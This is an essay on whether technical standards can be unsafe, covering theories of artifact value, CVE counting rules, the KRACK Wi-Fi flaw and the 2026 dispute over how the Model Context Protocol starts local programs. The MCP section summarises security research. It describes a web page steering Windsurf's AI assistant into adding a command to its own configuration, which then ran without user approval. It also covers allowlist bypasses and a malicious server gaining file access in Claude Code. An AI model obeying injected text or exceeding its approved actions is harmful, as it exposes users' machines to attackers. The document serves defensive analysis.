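On Klenk's account, an artifact embodies a positive value if and only if it gives some group of people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if and only if it gives them one that there is reason to oppose. An AK-47 makes it likely that someone who sets out to kill will succeed. There is strong moral reason to oppose making killing so easy, so the rifle embodies a negative value, whatever its designer intended.

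This avoids both of Klenk's objections to the intention account. Investigators can find out what people can do with an object by watching them or running tests, without having to know what the designer intended. Two identical objects in the same setting have the same value, and that value can change if the setting or the users' abilities change.

Klenk answers the possible objection that value which depends on users must come from use by arguing that an affordance depends on what people could do, whether or not anyone does it. A chair affords sitting even while it is empty. Europeans stranded in Greenland could not hunt with the local tools because they had never learned how, but the tools were still good for hunting because people with the right skills could use them.

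Tollon accepts this but thinks Klenk treats affordances too much alike, and adds two distinctions. The first is between possibilities that merely exist for someone and those that mean something to them. One walker may see a path as a way out of the forest, while another sees it as the way home. The second is between affordances that invite an action strongly and those that invite it weakly, a difference Tollon calls force. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but the AK-47 invites it more strongly because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible.

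Force also covers the small pushes that behavioural scientists call nudges. When Britain enrolled workers in pension schemes unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%, according to Tollon. Workers had the same choices before and after, so a list of what the scheme allowed would not show what changed. Such a list would also not show the difference between software that prompts the user for permission before each action and software that does so only if the user has found the right setting.

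### Whether the gun shares the agency

Verbeek goes further, arguing that people and artifacts share moral agency. The argument starts from the idea that technology mediates between people and the world and changes both. A gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and the person facing it into a potential victim. When someone is shot, Verbeek locates the agency in the gun and the shooter together, but adds that human responsibility remains important.

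The view also applies to less dramatic technology. Tollon repeats Verbeek's example of the microwave oven, which made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one. Eating alone became more convenient, which changed how people valued it. No single cook decided on that change, and the manufacturers may not have expected it.

Miller's practical objection is that people experience the same technology differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. If the case against neutrality rests on how it feels to hold a gun, it is unclear whose feelings should decide the question.

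Miller wants to supplement Verbeek's view with evidence that doesn't depend on personal experience. Affordances may supply some. Both guns made it easy to kill, but a conscript on a base and a frightened teenager on a dangerous street had very different reasons to use them. Tollon's first distinction describes this kind of difference. Researchers could count shootings in each setting without asking anyone how the gun felt. Neither they nor a safety engineer would need to decide whether guns share in agency.

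### A plug that fits every socket

An invented example shows how far the accounts differ. Suppose a company designs a travel plug with adjustable pins that fit every socket in the world. The company's only aim is to save travellers from carrying a bag of adapters. The plug therefore fits sockets with faulty wiring, industrial sockets that carry dangerous currents, and sockets with twice the voltage an appliance can take.

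A traveller uses it to connect a 120-volt hairdryer to a 240-volt socket. A simple heating element draws power equal to the voltage squared divided by the resistance, so doubling the voltage roughly quadruples the power. A hairdryer built for 1,200 watts starts drawing about 4,800 and catches fire. An ordinary plug probably wouldn't have fit the socket. The old mismatch between plugs was a nuisance, but it also prevented some dangerous connections.

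| Account | Does the plug bear a bad value? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Design intention | No. The company wanted convenience, not fires, though the plug doesn't embody safety either. | Evidence that the company wanted to cause the damage |
| No other justification | No verdict. The adjustable pins have an obvious innocent purpose. | A part whose only use is to defeat a socket's safety lock |
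| Function, including unintended harm | Yes, if good data show that the plug contributes to fires and the idea extends from inequality to physical harm. | Data showing that the fires have another cause |
| Affordance | Yes, where dangerous sockets are common. The plug also has a good value, because it lets people use safe sockets. | Safer wiring, or appliances that accept any voltage |
| Affordance graded by force | Yes, and more strongly, because the plug slides in without giving the traveller a reason to stop. | A voltage switch that the traveller has to set before the pins come out |

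The first two accounts were designed to identify purposes, and they work well for death camps and dikes but badly for the plug, because nobody intended the fires. This seriously limits their use in discussing standards, since the people who write standards rarely want anyone to get hurt. The other accounts can cover accidental hazards, though Heyndels' examples of unintended harm mostly concern social inequality, and applying them to fires takes an extra step.

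The plug is also a difficult case for Klenk's account, which describes an affordance as making an outcome more likely for someone who is aiming at it. That suits a rifle, but the traveller was trying to dry their hair. To apply the account, we have to say that the traveller had the ability to connect an appliance to a socket that would destroy it, and used that ability without knowing. There is clearly reason to oppose making that so easy, but a description of what people can do with an artifact needs to include what they can do by mistake.

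All of these verdicts are about the plug as an object. Whether its published drawings count as an artifact is a separate question.

### Everything affords some harm

The main worry about judging artifacts by their affordances is that too many would count as bad. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer takes years to beat his victim to death with a spoon. If any possible harm gave an artifact a bad value, every spoon and plug would be bad along with rifles, since a determined person can misuse any of them.

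Klenk replies that what matters is what an artifact affords to normal people in normal circumstances, and suggests asking how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. On the second question, a rifle rates higher as a weapon than a spoon because an attacker is more likely to succeed with it. But Klenk admits that any definition of "normal" will probably rely on value judgments or practical interests. A hairdryer manufacturer, for example, might say that travellers normally read the label, while a fire service might say that they don't.

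A threshold would make the test more definite. Suppose the plug causes 50 fires a year for every million travellers who use it. A regulator could decide that anything above 10 is unsafe. As with the rope's failure rate, the number of fires is a fact, but the regulator chooses the limit.

The alternative is to compare the plug with another design that does the same job. Suppose a version with a voltage cut-off costs slightly more and causes only five fires per million travellers. As with the two ropes on one cliff, the users and the setting are the same, so the other 45 fires come from the difference between the designs. A comparison also handles the case of the spoon, because a spoon that nobody could use as a weapon would save hardly any lives and would be worse for eating soup.

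A comparison still depends on which alternative people choose. The original plug might look very safe compared with bare wires pushed into the wall. It might look dangerous compared with a plug that fits only one country's sockets, but that plug doesn't do what travellers want. The fairest alternative keeps the benefit and changes as little else as possible. For a standard, that would often be the same standard with one more requirement.

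## Three senses in which a standard can be unsafe

A sceptic can accept that some artifacts are unsafe and still object that the word doesn't apply to standards, because a specification is only a text. The published drawings of a plug with adjustable pins can't start a fire, even though the plug can. Answering this objection requires an account of what a specification does, which philosophers of computing have tried to give.

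### What a specification can get wrong

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, points out that this definition is just mathematics until somebody decides that a program should follow it. Once a programmer decides this, a program that returns 3 for 12 and 18 is wrong and has to change. But suppose someone tries an unlabelled program on a few pairs of numbers and guesses that it calculates greatest common divisors. If it then returns 3 for 12 and 18, the guess is wrong and the program stays as it is. The definition is a specification in the first case and a theory in the second, depending on what people have agreed to correct when the definition and the program don't match.

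A specification can't malfunction in the way a product can, because a product malfunctions when it doesn't do what its specification requires, and the specification has no such requirements to meet itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's earlier remark that a text is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", meaning that people use it to decide which products are correct.

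People can still criticise a specification for the behaviour it defines as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer systems as a series of levels, each carrying out the one above, so the program carries out the specification and the specification carries out somebody's intention. One of its examples is a phone app that blocks nuisance calls. The specification requires the app to check each caller against a list and to update the list at a set interval. If the app updates once a month, a call centre with a new number will get through. The program has followed its specification, so the fault is in the specification. Turner accepts that people revise specifications for such reasons, and calls the picture in which only the product changes an idealisation.

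In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) say that an artifact dysfunctions if it fails to do its job, and misfunctions if it does its job but also has unintended, undesirable effects. A product that meets its specification and also injures people resembles a misfunction. Floridi et al. argue that a program, considered as a design rather than a single copy, can never dysfunction, because if no copy can do the job, somebody made a mistake in the design. The program can at most misfunction, and only under narrow conditions.

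*Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) argues against the idea that every software failure is a design error. If the same idea held for standards, their writers might seem responsible for nearly everything that goes wrong with them. The idea assumes that engineers completely control what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. In practice, software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and running it depends on many people's work. Standards writers have even less control than programmers, since other people write the products. A useful definition of an unsafe standard therefore has to allow for what builders are likely to do with the text.

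A standard seems to be an abstract artifact, as Irmak argues software is in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*. Irmak compares software to music. Breaking a Windows 7 disc destroys a copy but not Windows 7, just as burning a score doesn't destroy a symphony. Software has no location, but people create it at a particular time, and it would cease to exist if its authors were dead and no copy, running instance or memory of it remained. People also make a standard for a purpose, and they could have given it different requirements.

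On Irmak's account, a program remains the same program after an update. Firefox 6.0.2 fixed two bugs in Firefox 6.0.1 but was still the same browser. Likewise, the Model Context Protocol was still the same standard after its July 2026 revision, although the revision changed which products conform. A verdict on a standard's safety therefore needs to state which version it covers.

Some philosophers disagree with parts of this account. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, denies that programs need to have purposes, and Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, find no agreed meaning of "specification" that stands up to scrutiny. A definition of "unsafe" can avoid the dispute about purposes by referring only to which products conform and how much harm they do. But people still have to agree on which text is the specification in order to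 tell which products conform.

### The three definitions

Let *S* be one version of a standard, and *C(S)* the set of everything that conforms to it. Let *H* be the set of hazardous things, meaning those whose chance of causing serious harm in ordinary use is above some limit. Somebody has to choose the limit, as with the fires caused by the plug. Ordinary use includes expected attackers, such as burglars for a door lock and strangers on the internet for a web server.

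- Unsafe by requirement: everything that conforms is hazardous. In symbols, *C(S)* is not empty and *C(S)* ⊆ *H*.
- Unsafe by permission: some conforming products are safe, but an ordinary builder is likely to make a hazardous one. In symbols, *C(S)* ⊄ *H*, but Pr(*X* ∈ *H*) ≥ *p*, where *X* is a conforming product from an ordinary builder and *p* is a chosen level.
- Unsafe in combination: two conforming parts are each safe, but become hazardous once someone connects them in a way the standard provides for. In symbols, *x* and *y* belong to *C(S)* and neither belongs to *H*, but *x* + *y* ∈ *H*.

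Suppose a standard for remote login says that passwords MUST cross the network as readable text. The standard is unsafe by requirement, and even careful builders can't make a safe product that conforms, because encrypting the password violates the standard. If the standard says instead that builders MAY encrypt passwords, safe products are possible, and safety then depends on how many builders do so. Extension leads can be unsafe in combination, because a chain of them can overheat even if each is safe alone.

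The condition that *C(S)* is not empty excludes standards that contradict themselves. If nothing can conform to a standard, it is trivially true that everything that conforms is hazardous, but nobody is in danger. A standard also can't be unsafe both by requirement and by permission, because the first means that no conforming product is safe and the second means that some are.

Investigators need to look at what people build to find out whether a standard is unsafe by permission. An ordinary builder has normal skills and a deadline, and may have read the reference implementation's instructions but not the specification. If an audit of 100 conforming login products finds that 40 send readable passwords, 40% is a reasonable first estimate of the probability. But if all 40 use the same library, the audit has mostly measured one decision by the library's authors. They could bring the figure close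 to zero by changing a default, even if the standard stayed the same.

The definition of "unsafe in combination" is too easy to meet. It requires only one bad pair, and someone could probably find a bad pair under almost any standard. The definition should also require that people are reasonably likely to connect the parts in question. It should cover groups larger than two as well, since the firm that lost its customer list had connected three services.

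### Comparing a standard with an alternative

All three definitions need a limit, and comparing a standard with an alternative avoids some of the disagreement about where to set it, as it did for the plug. Let *R(S)* be the expected yearly harm if people use the standard *S*, and let *S′* be a feasible alternative that does the same job. The comparative measure is *R(S)* − *R(S′)*, which is positive when people would be safer with the alternative.

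Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand builders each release a server. Under *S*, servers SHOULD check a password, and 300 builders leave the check out. If an intruder has a 2% chance per year of breaking into a server without the check and a 0.1% chance with it, the expected number of break-ins is 300 × 0.02 + 700 × 0.001 = 6.7 a year. Under *S′*, servers MUST check a password, but 50 builders leave the check out anyway, so the expected number is 50 × 0.02 + 950 × 0.001 = 1.95 a year. The weaker wording of *S* therefore adds an expected 4.75 break-ins a year.

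The 50 careless servers don't conform to *S′*, but their break-ins still count, because the measure is a prediction of what would happen if the writers published *S′*, and some builders will ignore any standard. The measure also has to account for builders who abandon a standard because it is too demanding. Suppose 200 of the thousand builders react to *S′* by writing their own connectors, and half of those have no password check. If 40 of the remaining 800 also leave out the check, the total rises to about 3.7 break-ins a year, and the benefit of the stricter rule falls from 4.75 to about 3.

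A standard can do badly in this comparison without being unsafe in any of the three senses. If *S* leads to two deaths in a billion uses and *S′* leads to one, *S′* is better, but most people would call both safe. An unsafe standard can also do well in the comparison. Before computers were fast enough to encrypt everything, a login standard that exposed passwords may have been hazardous even though it had no feasible alternative.

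### What a defender of neutrality can accept

None of these definitions refers to a value, so someone who agrees with Pitt about neutrality can accept all of them as descriptions of risk but may still dispute who or what is at fault.

The claim that only uses can be unsafe is weakest when a standard is unsafe by requirement, meaning that every conforming product is hazardous in ordinary use. Telling people to use the products properly doesn't help. A defender can reply that adopting the standard was itself a use, and that people should have adopted another. But critics who call a standard unsafe mean roughly that it is unsafe to adopt.

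When a standard is unsafe by permission, its defender can blame the builders who left out the password check, since nobody made them leave it out. The claim about probability can still be true. If one driver in ten skids off a certain bend, each of those drivers may have been going too fast, and the bend may still be badly designed. Engineers can predict next year's accidents without deciding how to divide the blame.

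The defender's case is strongest when the risk comes from combining parts. Whoever connects the parts usually knows more about the setting than the standard's writers do. The end-to-end argument leaves many checks to the applications for the same reason. The risk is still real, but it is less clear that the writers could have reduced it.

The comparative measure fits Pitt's view that values lie in people's decisions, since publishing *S* when *S′* was available is a decision. A defender of Pitt's view who refuses to call a text bad can still say that its writers chose badly, provided they could have known about the difference in risk.

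### How vulnerability cataloguers count

Security professionals keep a shared catalogue of flaws, so they often have to decide whether a flaw is in a standard or in the products built on it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

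Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use the specification, the organisation MUST assign an identifier to each known vulnerable implementation. If there is no secure way, it MUST assign a single identifier, however many products have the flaw. If the organisation isn't sure, it SHOULD assign separate identifiers.

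The single identifier corresponds to a standard that is unsafe by requirement. Cataloguers have accepted for years that a flaw can belong to a standard. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, on a page dated January 2018, contain nearly the same test and explicitly allow identifiers for flaws in standards.

Rule 4.2.14 fits the other two senses poorly, because it depends on whether a secure way to follow the standard exists, not on how many builders find it. If 95% of builders get a standard wrong, their products receive separate identifiers, just as they would if 1% did. A long list of identifiers for separate products, such as those for MCP servers, could therefore reflect careless builders or a standard that is unsafe by permission. When cataloguers are unsure whether the standard is to blame, the rule for such cases also leads them to record flaws against products.

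Combinations fit even less well. The programme defines a vulnerability partly as a weakness in a product, and each record must list at least one product that is or might be affected. The definition also includes conditions that let someone violate a security policy, which is broad enough to cover the leaked customer list. But the record's author would still have to choose a product to list, even though all three services worked as designed.

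Even the basic test is hard to apply. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* (2024), a security company's commentary on an earlier version of the rules with the same wording, argues that nobody knows what "a secure way" means. It compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol. Rapid Reset received one identifier for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood received none for the protocol and dozens for products. According to Semgrep, neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and no single change fixed either. The number of identifiers is therefore weak evidence about where a flaw lies.

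### Insecure defaults and changing attitudes

Rule 4.1.3 comes closer to the idea of unsafe by permission. Under it, cataloguers SHOULD treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though the product's owner could change them. The CVE Program expanded its guidance on this in 2026. A default SHOULD count if it gives an attacker direct access, or if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented. Cataloguers MAY exclude a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. They SHOULD NOT count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to a safe default.

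The owner of a router that arrives with no password can make it secure by setting one, but many owners won't. Under rule 4.1.3, the flaw is in the router, not the owner's behaviour. This reasoning is about what ordinary people are likely to do, and it would apply equally well to a specification that makes encryption optional. But the rule itself covers only a product's settings, so it would apply to an official SDK that leaves encryption off but not directly to a sentence in the specification that allows this.

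The exception for well-documented defaults is harder to justify on grounds of risk. A warning in the manual makes a product safer only if people act on it. If an audit finds that just as many routers have no password after the manufacturer adds a warning, the risk hasn't changed, although the manufacturer may have a better excuse.

Rule 4.1.13 allows cataloguers to recognise new vulnerabilities when the circumstances around a product change. Its examples include a cryptographic algorithm that becomes insecure because computers get faster, and a change in attitudes towards protocols that send plain text. Telnet, a 1983 standard for remote login, normally sends everything as readable text, including passwords. Its users once thought this acceptable, but a cataloguer today may treat it as a vulnerability.

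The two examples involve different parts of the definitions. Faster computers make an attack more likely to succeed, so they increase the risk itself. A change in attitudes can lower the limit above which people call something hazardous, even if the risk stays the same. In both cases, a standard can become unsafe without any change to its text, so a verdict on its safety should include the date as well as the version number.

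### The 2017 flaw in Wi-Fi

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, researchers at KU Leuven, disclosed a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that then protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Attacks that exploit it became known as KRACK, for "key reinstallation attacks".

When a phone joins a protected network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. After the third message, the phone installs the key and starts numbering its packets. It encrypts each packet using both the key and the packet's number, so it must never use the same number twice with the same key. If two packets share a key and a number, someone who knows what one contains can work out much of the other.

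Radio messages can get lost, so an access point that doesn't receive the fourth message sends the third one again. The standard required phones to accept the repeat. A phone that followed the standard's description then installed the same key again and restarted its numbering. An attacker within radio range could cause this deliberately and read data the encryption was supposed to protect.

Other researchers had already proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Their proofs are still valid, but they didn't cover when a phone should install the key. A phone could therefore follow the specification, have every property in the proofs, and still expose its owner's messages. The specification was wrong when judged by its purpose of protecting those messages.

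Kudelski Security (2017) told its customers that the flaws were in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so any implementation of WPA2 was probably affected. But Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring repeats of the third message. They were still vulnerable to a related attack on the group key, which all the devices on a network share.

This standard appears to have been unsafe by requirement, but the repair makes that less certain. An updated phone still answers the repeated message, but it keeps its current key and continues its numbering. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, said that the updates needed no changes affecting how devices work together. If updated phones conform to the original text, then safe conforming products were always possible, and the standard was unsafe by permission, with a probability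 close to one. If the text required phones to reinstall the key, then updated phones break a rule in a way that no access point would detect, and the standard was unsafe by requirement.

The stricter reading seems better, because following the standard's description led to the flaw and ignoring part of it gave some protection. But the choice between readings matters little, because a text needs to change when nearly everyone who follows it ends up with the same hazard, even if a very careful reader could have avoided it.

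The CVE programme issued ten identifiers that distinguish the KRACK attacks by the type of key and the exchange involved. One covers reinstalling the group key when a device handles a sleep-mode message. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes the identifiers as a way to track affected products, but different products share the same identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry for the first, *CVE-2017-13077*, links to advisories from both Lenovo and Cisco.

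Under the current rule 4.2.14, ten separate flaws in a specification with no secure way of use would receive ten shared identifiers. But if an updated phone counts as a secure way of using the specification, the rule would require a separate identifier for each vulnerable implementation, and the ten shared identifiers wouldn't comply. The answer depends on whether "using" a specification means following its text or only working with other products that do, which the rules don't define. The KRACK flaws will keep their identifiers either way, because changes to the rules don't apply retroactively.

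The standard's maintainers responded with an official countermeasure against reinstalling keys, which lets us compare the standard with a version of itself that has one more safeguard. The new version was safer but still flawed. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that an attacker could still make devices reinstall the group key by combining two types of message, one that delivers keys and one for sleep mode. They also found mistakes in particular products, such as devices that reused random numbers that should have been new each time. They concluded that key reinstallation was harder to prevent than expected, and recommended building a formal model of the standard. The standard's writers could use such a model to look for hazards in how conforming devices behave before anyone builds the devices.

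## The 2026 dispute over how MCP starts local programs

After KRACK, the maintainers of the Wi-Fi standard accepted that it needed repair. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the Model Context Protocol, and Anthropic answered that the software was behaving as expected. The two companies agreed on what the software does, but not on whether that behavior is a flaw or who should deal with it.

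### From a line of text to a running program

In a local MCP connection, the client starts the server, so it has to know which program to run. Products usually store this information in a configuration, a short text that names a program and what to run it on, such as Python and the file `myapp.py`. The product passes the text to the SDK, which asks the operating system to start the program. The client then tries to exchange MCP messages with the program.

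If the program isn't an MCP server, the client reports a failed connection, but the program has already run. If the configuration names a command that deletes files, the command will delete them before the client shows an error. *Ox Security Report*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, calls this "Execute First, Validate Never". But a program can't answer a message until it is running, so any client has to start a program before it can check whether it is an MCP server.

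Who writes the configuration matters more. If the product's developer writes it, outsiders can't change which program runs. But if the product takes it from a web form, a downloaded file or text that an AI agent has edited, anyone who controls that source can run commands with the product's permissions.

### What OX Security tested

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's research began with GPT Researcher, an agent that lets users add a local MCP server by typing a command. The researchers found that any command they typed ran on the machine hosting the agent. They first suspected a library from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, but then traced the behaviour to MCP's official SDK. OX reports the same behaviour in the SDKs for every supported language.

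The team then looked for other products that passed outsiders' text to this function. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four routes:

- Some products had a settings page where a user could enter a command. Bisheng required a login but let anyone register, and LangFlow gave access to anyone who asked.
- DocsGPT and Letta offered only remote connections on their settings pages, but their servers still accepted requests for local ones.
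- Flowise and Upsonic had foreseen the danger and used an allowlist, which permits only certain named programs. OX got past both because some of the permitted programs can run other programs.
- In the code editor Windsurf, a malicious web page could lead the AI assistant to add an entry to the editor's own MCP configuration. Windsurf then ran the entry without asking the user.

OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 registries, the directories where people find MCP servers, and nine published it. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* adds that GitHub rejected it and Cline didn't respond. This is a separate weakness, because a malicious server from a registry harms people when they install and run it. A stricter SDK would not protect them if it still let them run the servers they chose.

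| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 disclosures | Reports that OX sent to projects and companies | How many recipients agreed that they had a flaw |
| 12 CVE identifiers | Products with an identifier in OX's updated advisory | How many products OX checked and found safe |
| 6 live services | Services with real customers on which OX ran commands | How typical those services are |
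| 9 of 11 registries | Registries that published the test server | How many people would have installed it |
| 7,374 servers | Public machines that OX found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices | How many would run a stranger's command |
| Up to 200,000 instances | OX's estimate of all vulnerable installations | The true number |
| More than 150 million downloads | Copies of the software that people or automated systems fetched | How many of them anyone could attack |

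The last two figures made the headlines but are the weakest measures of the danger. flyingpenguin attributes 73 million downloads to the official Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, for a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the SDK, so a single installation may be counted twice. A developer who downloads the SDK and writes a fixed command into a product exposes nobody to this problem.

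The estimate of 200,000 is about 27 times the number of machines that OX found. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) presents the estimate alongside a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April. The scan can't confirm or refute the estimate, because it counted publicly reachable services whether or not they start local programs, and it could miss products that start local programs but aren't publicly reachable servers.

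The six live services are better evidence, since OX ran commands on them. They show that companies with paying customers had made this mistake, though not how common it is. OX also has a commercial interest in the problem. When it published the research, it announced that its products could now detect the pattern.

### Why Anthropic called it expected

Anthropic's longer explanations reached the public through OX. In one reply, which flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic said that launching programs is an explicit part of how these servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". In another, which ITPro quotes, Anthropic said that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file.

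The point about approval makes sense for a code editor on someone's own computer. Cursor, another code editor, gave OX a similar answer. But on a hosted service, the person filling in the form may be an attacker using somebody else's machine, so asking that person to approve the command doesn't protect the machine's owner.

LangChain replied that application developers should check input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, replied that the specification calls for starting a program. OX is also the source for both replies.

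The MCP project's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. It warns that the SDK's local connection "is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't restrict what the local program can do. The SDK doesn't protect a client from a malicious local server, because the server is already running code on the user's machine. But this warning covers two programs that are already connected, whereas the attacker in OX's cases is a third party who chooses which program to start.

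Under the same policy, the project accepts reports of flaws in the specification as well as in the SDKs. It therefore allows that a standard can be at fault, but it denies that this behaviour is a fault.

The local connection can also reasonably be called a secure default. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends it for servers on a user's own machine because it allows only the client to access the server. A local server that listens for web requests may be open to other programs, and even to web pages the user visits. Limiting access is a real advantage, but it only affects what can communicate with a server after it starts.

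The maintainers had known about a closely related danger since at least July 2025. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) warned that clients offering one-click installation could run hidden commands, and that their developers might create this danger unknowingly. The project adopted the proposal, which requires these clients to show the user the complete command and get explicit approval before running it. This rule didn't change the format of any message, so the maintainers could have added other rules about starting programs in the same way.

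The one-click rule would not have prevented most of the cases in OX's advisory. On the hosted services, the dialog would have appeared to the attacker. In Windsurf, nobody clicked to install anything, because the assistant edited the configuration file itself.

### The comparison with git and npm

The most detailed defence of the design was *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), by the chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company. Hirschberg accepts that OX's research is sound and that the products had real bugs, but argues that a file naming a command for a tool to run is an ordinary part of software development. The package manager npm runs commands that a package's author has listed, and the version-control program git runs scripts from its "hooks" folder. Jupyter, a data analysis tool, has used configuration files much like MCP's since about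 2015.

On this view, a vulnerability appears only when untrusted input reaches the part that runs commands. Hirschberg's example is a 2024 flaw in git that let a malicious project write into the hooks folder while a user was copying the project. Cataloguers gave that flaw an identifier but didn't treat the hooks folder itself as a vulnerability.

Hirschberg also ranks these tools by how hard it is to get a command past the user. Direnv, which sets up a project's working environment, ranks strongest because it asks for approval again whenever its file changes. MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor ranks in the middle because the user approves each server and restarts the client. Some features of the code editor VS Code and the software-packaging tool Docker rank last because they don't ask for approval.

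This is a good answer to OX's suggestion that MCP is uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show that MCP is safe. Hirschberg reports that a worm used npm's install commands in 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages. If npm and MCP share a design, the worm is evidence that the design causes harm. Also, the ranking describes desktop applications, but OX ran its commands on hosted services that had no such approval step.

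Hirschberg does think AI agents have changed the risk. The older tools rely on a person looking at a configuration file before the computer acts on it. An agent that has read a malicious web page can write to any of these files, including MCP's, and a person may never look. Hirschberg concludes that all such tools need stronger checks and that changing one SDK won't solve the problem.

### What a change to the SDKs could do

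OX mainly argues that Anthropic could have protected thousands of products by changing the code they share. Of the ten affected products in OX's table at publication, three had a fix, one had added a warning, and six were listed only as "reported". Repairing products one at a time was evidently slow. The LangFlow maintainers took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge the report directly, according to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*.

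The changes OX suggested would not all work equally well. An SDK could permit only certain named programs, but Flowise and Upsonic did this, and OX got past both. Hirschberg notes that any such list fails if it permits tools for running downloaded packages, since those tools can run any package. Many MCP servers start through these tools, so blocking them would break ordinary installations.

A stricter version would have the developer write complete commands in advance and let users choose among them. An outsider could then start only what the developer had approved. This would suit a company whose staff use five known servers, but not a product that people buy to connect any server they like.

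OX also proposed a flag, a setting that developers would have to turn on before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that the flag's name should state the danger. Developers could still build anything, but they would first have to type something like "allow unsafe commands", which a colleague reviewing the code could search for.

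The flag is OX's best proposal because it avoids the main objection to the others. TechTalks reports that Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft defended the design mainly for its flexibility. Flexibility is a good reason not to impose a fixed list of programs, but the flag would only require a developer to add one line of code. The comparison with git and npm isn't an argument against the flag either, since Hirschberg praises a tool that makes people stop and approve.

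Some developers would copy the flag from an example without thinking. The flag would also protect a product only once its developers had installed the new SDK, so OX's claim that a fix upstream would have "instantly protected" millions of users is too strong. Nobody has tested how many mistakes the flag would prevent, but even a modest reduction might justify such a small change.

### Changes after the report

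ITPro reports that Anthropic updated its security policy after hearing from OX. The new text advised caution, especially with local connections, and emphasised that developers are responsible for securing their own code. This made the danger easier to discover only for developers who read the policy.

The July 2026 revision did not change the design. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) restricts which programs a client may start.

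In September, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic's position was still "expected behavior" and that repairs were left to individual projects. It also covers a new OX test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an older model. A user gave a malicious server permanent permission when it requested a harmless file. The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. OX says Anthropic replied that this was the documented effect of permanent permission. As in April, Anthropic treated the user's approval as the safeguard, while OX argued that people approve more than they realise.

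### Which layer is at fault

The specification doesn't require clients to do anything unsafe. Model Context Protocol's chapter on local connections has rules about line breaks and about shutting a server down, but none about where the command comes from. A client that runs only commands its developer wrote therefore conforms and avoids the danger. A client could even omit local connections, because Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), the version in force when OX published, only recommends that clients support them. FastMCP's makers were right that the specification calls for starting a program, but it doesn't require clients to let strangers choose which one.

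Whether the standard is unsafe by permission depends on how often ordinary builders make the mistake, which OX's figures don't measure. OX counts more than 200 affected open-source projects, and flyingpenguin says more than 32,000 code repositories depend on the SDK. The ratio, about 0.6%, is a poor estimate of how often builders make the mistake, because nobody checked all 32,000 repositories and many of them presumably never let anyone else choose a command.

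The rate is probably much higher among products that let users add servers. OX Security lists five identifiers that other researchers had already obtained for similar flaws, including one for MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. Two of the products in OX's study had tried to prevent the problem and failed. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain every case, since the project's own developers and builders who knew about the problem also got it wrong. A fair way to test this would be to take a random sample of products that let users add servers and count how many run a stranger's command.

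The evidence points more clearly to a fault in the reference implementation, the SDK, than in the specification. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) blames the SDK's "unsafe defaults". Strictly speaking, the SDK has no default command, since the developer has to supply one, but nothing in it makes a developer stop before passing a stranger's text to the operating system. That is a weakness in the SDK's design, even if every resulting bug is also a bug in a product.

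In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite argues that the SDK relies on the product to check the command, so the fault lies in products that let untrusted input through. Smimite's company makes an MCP server that never starts other servers, so the server isn't exposed to this attack. The argument correctly describes how each break-in happened, but it doesn't explain why so many teams made the same mistake. A shared function that accepts anything without a warning is probably part of the reason.

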